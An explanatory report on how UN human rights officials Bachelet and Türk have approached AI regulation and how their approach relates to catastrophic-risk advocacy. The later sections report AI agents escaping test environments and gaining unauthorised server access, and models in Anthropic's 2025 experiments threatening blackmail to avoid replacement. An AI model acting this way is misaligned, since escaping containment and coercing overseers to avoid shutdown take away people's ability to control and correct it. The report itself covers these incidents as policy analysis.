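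On 14 February 2024, Türk said at Stanford that companies and countries had "largely failed" to uphold human rights in developing AI, according to The Stanford Daily's *U.N. High Commissioner for Human Rights cautions against AI* (2024). He said training data "almost inevitably contain hateful and discriminatory ideas". With more than 60 countries due to hold elections that year, he also warned of cheap, powerful propaganda and of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people. Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor on the panel, added that people would also start "disbelieving in true stuff". That harm is hard to bring before a court because no single fake causes it. In a speech from the same period, Türk warned that replacing creative workers could deepen inequality where people lack social protection, according to Digital Watch's *UN High Commissioner urges human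 rights-centric approach to mitigate risks*.

Peggy Hicks, a senior OHCHR official, discussed Bachelet's moratorium with the Stanford audience. She said the UN had called for a pause in the areas where violations were most likely, but the technology seemed to be advancing fastest in those areas, and governments were writing exceptions for policing and national security. Stanford HAI quoted her as concluding that "we've yet to make progress on that front."

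### From companies to states

Over the next two years, OHCHR produced reports that described duties in more detail. In July 2024 it presented a survey of what UN human rights bodies had recommended on digital technology and where the gaps were, according to the Geneva Centre's *Presentation of OHCHR's Mapping Report on Human Rights* (2024). In a 2025 report on technology companies, OHCHR advised states to require companies to carry out human rights due diligence throughout an AI system's life, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *OHCHR report was presented on the application of guiding principles*. This advice was firmer than Bachelet's cautious wording in 2021. The office also made recommendations to investors and drew attention to the exploitative conditions in which many workers label and clean data for AI.

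On 7 July 2025, Türk told a Geneva meeting marking 20 years of the UN's World Summit on the Information Society that in a time of massive change "we need more human rights, not less" (UN News, *Human rights must anchor the digital age, says UN's Türk*). The same day, the Human Rights Council adopted resolution 59/11, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025), without a vote. OHCHR wrote its 2026 report on states under that resolution.

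Türk's public language had sharpened by November 2025, when he told the UN's annual forum on business and human rights that "human rights can be the first casualty" when powerful technology companies introduce tools such as generative AI. According to New Era's *UN rights chief warns over generative AI*, he called the threats to privacy, political participation, free expression and work "clear and present", and said that AI without safeguards could become "a modern-day Frankenstein's monster". He also observed that some governments were repealing laws that require companies to respect human rights. UN News' *AI misuse and corporate influence present 'clear and present' challenge* reports that he urged them to reverse course, announced a helpdesk on business and human rights, and backed negotiations on a binding treaty for companies. The repeals weaken his approach because, until such a treaty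 exists, the legal duties of AI companies depend on national laws of this kind.

*AI must be based on inclusivity, accountability and global standards* (Sharma, 2026) is an interview with Türk at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In it, Türk compared AI with medicines, which companies test at length before they sell them. The comparison suggests something like Bachelet's moratorium, because a drug company generally has to satisfy a regulator before it can sell anything. But Türk asked only that companies carry out human rights impact assessments when they design, launch and market AI tools. He also hoped that power would no longer lie with "a handful of companies in North America". Human rights law offers few tools against concentrated power as such, and Türk had sensibly pointed to competition law in his July 2023 speech.

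### The 2026 report on states' due diligence

OHCHR's report A/HRC/62/33, published on 18 June 2026, deals with what governments must do, whereas earlier UN work on due diligence had concentrated on companies. García Salamanca, in *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, traces the report's legal argument to two cases about harm across borders. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a private smelter that damaged land in the United States. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines that it must have known were in its waters. OHCHR took from these cases the standard that a state answers for dangers it knows about or ought to know about. Under this standard, a ministry that buys software to detect benefit fraud cannot claim that it was unaware of the risk of bias, because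 researchers have documented such bias for years.

OHCHR relied most heavily on a May 2025 advisory opinion by the Inter-American Court of Human Rights on the climate emergency, which requires forward-looking risk assessment based on the best available science, independent monitoring and access to remedies. Governments outside the Americas can object that this is a regional court's opinion about another subject. OHCHR answers that AI makes the duty more demanding. AI systems are opaque, more so when several agents act together, and they use large amounts of personal data. A small error rate can quickly affect a whole population, and supply chains cross so many borders that no single state oversees them.

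García Salamanca groups the resulting duties under four headings: preventing harm, regulating companies, providing remedies, and ensuring participation and international cooperation. In practice they might apply to an immigration ministry that wants to buy a language model to summarise asylum interviews. (The example is invented.)

Before signing, the ministry would commission an independent assessment of whether the summaries omit or invent details, and whether they do so more often in some languages. It would consult refugees and their lawyers, and write monitoring and accountability into the contract. OHCHR gave particular attention to purchasing because many public bodies buy AI without binding human rights standards. A supervisory authority could investigate the vendor and order an audit. The system would appear in a public register, and an applicant could contest a decision and have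 a person review it, as CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* describes. The ministry would keep checking for errors after launch and cooperate with other countries where the vendor operates.

If the assessment showed that the model kept inventing facts and nobody could fix it, the precautionary principle would apply. In environmental law, this principle says that scientific uncertainty does not excuse failing to prevent serious harm. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, OHCHR advises states to refrain from deploying AI, or to prohibit it, in high-risk settings if they cannot effectively mitigate the risks. These settings include policing, border management, welfare and military uses. García Salamanca reads this as shifting the burden of proof to the state, which must show that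 a deployment is safe. If so, Türk's office restored the burden that Bachelet had placed on the authorities and that the Human Rights Council had dropped in 2021.

García Salamanca also identifies the main weakness, that OHCHR did not explain how anyone would enforce these duties against a government that lacks the will or expertise to carry them out. The recommendations end by inviting states to use the office's advisory services.

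### What became of the moratorium

| Subject | Bachelet, 2021 | Türk and OHCHR, 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that cannot comply with human rights law | Ban | Ban or suspend (2023); prohibit or do not deploy where states cannot mitigate the risks (2026) |
| High-risk systems | Moratorium on sale and use until adequate safeguards exist | Precautionary principle, applied in each high-risk setting |
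| Facial recognition in public | Moratorium with stated conditions | Strict limits or prohibition "as appropriate" (2023) |
| Emotion recognition and individual crime prediction | Criticised, but not on the list of bans | Ban (2023) |
| Due diligence by companies | States may require or encourage it | States should require it (2025) |
| Openness and redress | Public registers, notice, audits, remedies | The same, with more on purchasing, human review and the right to contest decisions |
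| Military AI | One sentence on autonomous weapons | Among the high-risk settings (2026) |

Most of Bachelet's programme therefore continued, and the parts on due diligence became stricter. Türk repeated her call to suspend AI systems only in the narrower form he used in July 2023. The 2026 recommendations, as listed by the University of Padova Human Rights Centre and CADE, include no moratorium. Campaigners continued to use Bachelet's original calls. Amnesty International (2024), for example, cited her ban and both of her moratoriums when it advised on the Council of Europe's draft AI convention.

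Unlike a moratorium, the precautionary principle applies case by case, so a vendor rejected by one ministry can still sell to another. It is probably the better approach for generative AI, because a state can keep a language model out of asylum decisions while allowing it in schools. But OHCHR gained little by giving up a firmer demand on facial recognition in public, where Bachelet's conditions were already clear.

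### A second term with less money

On 24 July 2026 the General Assembly gave Türk a second four-year term by 144 votes to 10, with 13 abstentions. He will be the first High Commissioner to serve two full terms. The United States had tried to postpone the vote, and Russia had proposed to extend his term by only 81 days, according to the UN's meeting record. Both countries voted against him, as did Israel.

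Opposition to Türk's second term concerned issues other than AI. Brunnstrom (2026) reported in *UN assembly approves mandate extension for rights chief, despite US warning* that Türk had criticised Russia's war in Ukraine and Israel's conduct in Gaza, and had called for investigations into deaths in US immigration custody. China voted for him. In AP's *UN human rights chief wins second term despite opposition*, Kenneth Roth, the former head of Human Rights Watch, accused him of abandoning the Uyghurs by failing to follow up Bachelet's 2022 report on abuses in Xinjiang. Türk's office says it has used private talks and public advocacy with Beijing.

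American opposition still matters for AI because most of the leading developers are American and Türk's approach depends on governments to regulate them. The United States had already disengaged from the Human Rights Council in 2025, according to *AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026), Michael West Media's account of his September speech about this risk. Before the July vote, the US representative threatened to reassess his country's funding of the UN, to which it already owed nearly $4 billion in regular and peacekeeping dues. Cuts in US funding have forced OHCHR to shed staff and reduce its work in countries where violations are occurring, according to CIVICUS Lens' *A divided vote for the UN's human rights chief*. The same office is now offering to help governments worldwide carry out the assessments in its 2026 report.

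## How does her approach differ from a focus on catastrophic risk, and are the two converging?

Bachelet asked whether governments and companies violate people's rights when they use AI. Researchers who focus on catastrophic risk ask whether an AI system could cause mass death or permanently escape human control, whatever its owner intended. For several years the two groups competed for governments' attention. They now ask for many of the same measures, and in September 2026 Türk added the fear of an "existential risk to humanity", the extreme case of catastrophic risk, to his office's argument. They still differ mainly over what should trigger a ban. Bachelet wanted to prohibit or suspend particular uses of AI, whereas many proposals for preventing catastrophe would limit a system's capabilities.

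### The case for focusing on catastrophe

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety. They called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but proposed no policy. That November, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. They warned that misuse or loss of control of the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and also listed human rights, fairness and privacy among the issues governments should address.

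The demands later became more specific. At the UN General Assembly in September 2025, the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 200 prominent figures backed, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*. The signatories wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits on what AI may do or be used for, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The campaign's examples included giving AI command of nuclear arsenals, as well as mass surveillance and social scoring, as The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) reported. Bachelet had asked states to ban government social scoring four years earlier.

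The International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026, describes an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may choose useless or harmful rules, while those that wait for proof may act too late. More than 100 experts wrote the report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel. In July he said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to UN News.

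| | Bachelet's approach | Focus on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | Violations of privacy, equality and other rights, mostly by systems already in use | Mass death or irreversible loss of human control, mostly from more capable systems |
| Who is harmed | Identifiable people, often poor or from minorities | Everyone, including future generations |
| Evidence | Documented harm; for high-risk uses, proof of safeguards before use resumes | Laboratory tests, near misses and forecasts |
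| Who must act | Every state, through laws and courts; companies, through due diligence | Above all the few states that host leading developers, and the developers themselves |
| Remedy | Ban or suspend the use; give victims redress | Limit capabilities, test before release and keep the ability to shut systems down |

Bachelet also used the word "catastrophic" when she presented her 2021 report, but she meant harm to people's rights from existing systems. Losing its income because software wrongly flags it for fraud can be catastrophic for a family in her sense, but not in the sense of the Bletchley Declaration.

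The two approaches to evidence are closer than the table suggests. Bachelet's moratoriums were precautionary, because she did not want states to wait for each high-risk system to injure someone before acting.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Rights groups have often said that a focus on catastrophic risk distracts from present harms. When technologists called for a pause in training powerful models in March 2023, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute replied that a focus on long-term risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". In the AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, she also pointed out that companies like Google and Microsoft were poised to dominate the market. Before the AI summit in Britain, Amnesty International warned the government against "speculative discourses" in *Global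 UK artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023). In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), campaigners who had attended asked for regulation of well-established harms.

In a 2025 Le Monde op-ed, *AI as it is being developed is fuelling a global system*, a coalition that included Amnesty International France and Access Now more bluntly called future existential risks "a distraction" and listed harms that had already happened. For example, one American tool for predicting reoffending had labelled Black defendants high-risk twice as often as white ones.

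Part of this objection is that a focus on catastrophic risk can serve companies' interests. An executive who warns about a future superintelligence can appear responsible without answering questions about the products the company sells today. Large companies can also afford expensive safety tests more easily than small competitors can.

Defenders of the catastrophic-risk agenda can reply that governments can work on both problems. The European Union's AI Act, finished after the Bletchley summit, bans social scoring and also puts safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A binding limit on those models would also burden the largest companies most. Some of the risk is no longer hypothetical. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped a test environment. They ran code on dozens of servers belonging to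 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software, and gained full access to one, according to *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’* (Katanich, 2026).

The reply is a persuasive reason to take catastrophic risk seriously, but the two kinds of work still compete for money and staff. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen will not show whether a welfare office's software discriminates. OHCHR is short of funds, so it has to choose how much of each to do.

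### Can human rights law prevent a disaster that has never happened?

Human rights law has its own weakness in dealing with catastrophic risk. Its central test asks whether an interference with a right is lawful, necessary and proportionate. This works best when an authority has done something to an identifiable person, who can complain to a court that can order the authority to stop and pay compensation. If a disaster kills most people or permanently disables governments, there will be no court to hear a complaint.

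The Hugging Face incident shows a related problem with lists of prohibited uses. OpenAI's agents broke in during testing, before any police force or employer had used them on anybody, so such a list would have missed the danger. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) makes this point about Europe's bans, which all concern how people apply AI to other people and don't limit what a system may be capable of. The criticism applies less to Bachelet's proposals, because she wanted human rights due diligence to cover the design and development of AI as well as its use. But she gave no guidance on what a developer should do about a model that might break out of a test.

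The right to life, in Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, brings the human-rights approach closer to a focus on catastrophic risk. General Comment 36, adopted by the Human Rights Committee in 2018, interprets Article 6 as requiring states to take reasonable measures against foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private companies. A state can violate this duty even if nobody dies. The duty also covers companies on its territory whose activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the lives of people abroad. A government that hosts an AI developer could therefore breach the duty by failing to require containment of dangerous models, even before any disaster and without any individual victim.

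The Committee had already applied this reasoning to catastrophe. In the same comment, it says that the threat or use of nuclear weapons is incompatible with respect for the right to life, and that states must act to stop the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction. Human rights law can therefore require states to prevent catastrophic harm, not only to compensate people afterwards.

Human rights law lacks a way to decide how likely a disaster must be before a state has to act. In *Teitiota v. New Zealand*, published in 2020, a man from Kiribati argued that New Zealand had endangered his life by deporting him to islands threatened by rising seas. The UN Human Rights Committee accepted that Kiribati might become uninhabitable in 10 to 15 years, but found no violation because there was still time for protective measures. His case concerned one deportation, for which he had to show a personal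 risk, so the threshold for a general duty of prevention may be lower. Still, the science of sea-level rise is much firmer than any estimate of the chance that AI will escape human control.

Suppose, for illustration, that experts put the chance of an AI disaster that kills all eight billion people at one in a thousand. A risk analyst could multiply the two numbers to get an expected loss of eight million lives and conclude that very costly precautions are justified. Under General Comment 36, a judge could instead decide that a one-in-a-thousand chance is too remote to be foreseeable, or that halting an industry would be a disproportionate burden.

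Enforcement is again the larger obstacle. China has not ratified the Covenant. The United States has, but it does not let individuals complain to the Committee and has long denied that the treaty obliges it to protect people outside its territory. Türk therefore has a sound legal reason, based on the right to life, to speak about catastrophic AI, but he cannot use it to compel the two countries that matter most.

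### Türk's two statements in September 2026

On 7 September, Türk opened the Human Rights Council's 63rd session with a half-hour speech, mostly about wars and repression. In the part on technology, he agreed with people inside the industry who fear that advanced AI could become "an existential risk to humanity". He added that AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off, "is AI that is too powerful" (Türk, 2026, *HRC 63*).

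The escape was presumably the Hugging Face incident, and there had been others. Anthropic said in July that its model Claude had left test environments and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, according to Gizmodo's *UN human rights chief says a handful of men have almost unlimited*. The remark about blackmail probably referred to experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, in which 16 models were each given the role of an office assistant in a fictional company. Some threatened to expose an executive's affair when they learned that he planned to replace them. The escapes are stronger evidence than the blackmail because they were real breaches, while Anthropic had built the blackmail scenario to provoke bad behaviour.

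Türk asked for "cast iron guarantees" of safety. At a minimum, he wanted red lines agreed among countries that host AI developers or belong to their supply chains, independent verification, and closer cooperation on security within the industry. He said he would write to AI companies within days. He also joined calls for an urgent ban on weapons that kill without human involvement, citing reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians the month before. The Next Web reported that he named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but he named no AI company in the speech.

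Türk did not explain how AI might threaten humanity. A spokeswoman later said that failures of powerful systems could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions, according to The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*. Such disruption would be very serious but well short of extinction.

Türk's promised letter followed on 14 September, addressed to governments as well as developers. In the intervening week, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned, warning that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by 2030. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had then published an essay calling for companies to take enough time over safeguards and for outside evaluation of their models. Leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid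 ‘existential risks’* (2026) reports that Türk welcomed the proposal but called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient". He wrote that no company should decide by itself which risks the world must accept.

He asked the host countries to require by law that companies report serious incidents and carry out human rights due diligence, and that authorities verify what AI systems can do. He named China and the United States as the leaders in frontier AI (the most capable models) and urged them to align their rules so that competition does not produce a "race to the bottom".

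The letter also raised rights groups' older concerns. Türk wrote that AI's harms are already happening and "are not hypothetical". *Todos los derechos humanos están en riesgo* (2026), from the Chilean broadcaster 24horas, quotes his examples: well-documented discrimination, automated services that leave marginalised people further behind, disinformation, and surveillance that may erode privacy irreversibly. He argued that governments should judge AI's risks primarily by their impact on human rights, and listed the rights to life, food, privacy, health and security as under threat.

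### Did Türk change the approach or extend it?

Türk's legal argument in September extended Bachelet's. Like her, he relied on states' duty to protect people from companies, preferred law to voluntary promises and asked for due diligence. In June his office had already advised states to take precautions where they could not control AI's risks. He needed no new theory to add the right to life to the rights at stake, because General Comment 36 on the right to life had existed for eight years.

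Türk's idea of what to restrict changed. Bachelet's bans and moratoriums concerned what police forces, welfare offices and companies do with AI. When Türk called a system "too powerful", he judged it by its capabilities and behaviour, even if nobody had yet used it against anyone. As recently as February he had asked companies only for human rights impact assessments.

The new position is still vague. Türk did not say which capabilities should lie beyond a red line, who would verify compliance, or whether development should stop in the meantime. He also used "existential" loosely, writing in the letter of "greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives", which could include unemployment and disinformation. He may therefore not fully share the view of researchers who use the word to mean human extinction.

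### Convergence beyond the UN

Some rights groups soon went further than Türk. On 29 September more than 60 organisations and experts called for an immediate global moratorium on frontier AI; the count comes from Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Their statement, reproduced in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), mentions the existential threat alongside fraud, surveillance and lost entry-level jobs. The moratorium would cover development, financing and sale until governments and companies meet five conditions:

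- independent certification before release, including effective means of containment and shutdown
- disclosure of safety spending, serious incidents and failed tests
- mandatory human rights and environmental due diligence, with civil and criminal liability for executives
- a ban on capabilities that nobody can reliably control, such as self-improvement that outruns containment
- strict controls on AI in critical sectors, including health and finance

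This has the structure of Bachelet's moratorium, but the groups applied it to a class of powerful models. They defined frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm. That definition has the same flaw as Bachelet's undefined "high risk", because it leaves a regulator to guess which models qualify.

Media Rights Agenda did not sign the 2025 op-ed that dismissed existential risk, so the two texts may differ partly because they come from different groups. However, the Institute for Human Rights and Business listed loss of control in high-stakes settings among its concerns in its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, which is another sign of a shift.

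Researchers worried about catastrophe have also moved toward human-rights concerns. In March, Bengio and Stuart Russell, another leading AI researcher, signed The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026) with Mary Robinson, one of Bachelet's predecessors as High Commissioner, and Kate Crawford, a prominent critic of the AI industry. They listed mass surveillance and discrimination alongside biological and nuclear risks, and wanted AI safety "broadened to include its social, political, and economic impact". According to The Decoder, Russell had earlier described a statement against the race to superintelligence as a "proposal to require adequate safety measures". Bachelet had likewise made the end of her proposed moratorium depend on "adequate safeguards".

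Advocates of the human-rights approach and people focused on catastrophic risk agree mostly about procedure. Both now want independent checks, incident reports, binding law and some prohibitions. They could still disagree sharply about a model that passes every test for dangerous capabilities but is then used by a government to track its opponents. They could also disagree about a well-contained research model whose use violates nobody's rights but could help design a virus. A regulator needs separate rules for those two cases.

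Türk has kept concern about power at the centre of his argument. In September he complained that "a handful of men" control AI. On 19 November he called the way it is run "medieval" and described an age-old story of power, according to Euronews' *AI being run in a 'medieval' way, says UN rights chief* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres gave much the same warning at the Global Dialogue in July, according to The Next Web. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so most of the follow-up will fall to his successor.

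### Bachelet since leaving office

Bachelet was a candidate to succeed António Guterres as UN secretary-general. Brazil, Chile and Mexico nominated her in February 2026, but Chile withdrew its support in late March, soon after José Antonio Kast became president. In the Security Council's second informal poll, on 21 August, two members encouraged her candidacy, down from six in July, while six discouraged it and seven gave no opinion. She placed seventh of eight candidates, according to PassBlue figures cited in MercoPress' *Bachelet concedes difficulty of her UN bid* (2026). Asked at a public event in Santiago on 3 September why she wanted the job, she joked that it was perhaps because she knew she would not get it.

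Her recent remarks on AI closely follow her 2021 position. Alexander Heffner, an American television host who interviewed her for a documentary series, quoted her in a letter to the Chilean magazine The Clinic, *Michelle Bachelet, la mejor candidata para prevenir los peligros de la IA* (2026). She told him that developers should ask how a system might affect human rights before they build it, and that she thought Silicon Valley was not doing so. She also wanted governments to protect workers displaced by AI.

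Heffner presented her as the candidate best able to save humanity from a machine takeover, but that framing is his own. Nothing he quotes from her concerns extinction or loss of control, and she did not sign The Elders' declaration. He also wrote that the United States was rejecting a leader who would restrain AI, but the American criticism that MercoPress reports was mainly about her position on reproductive rights.
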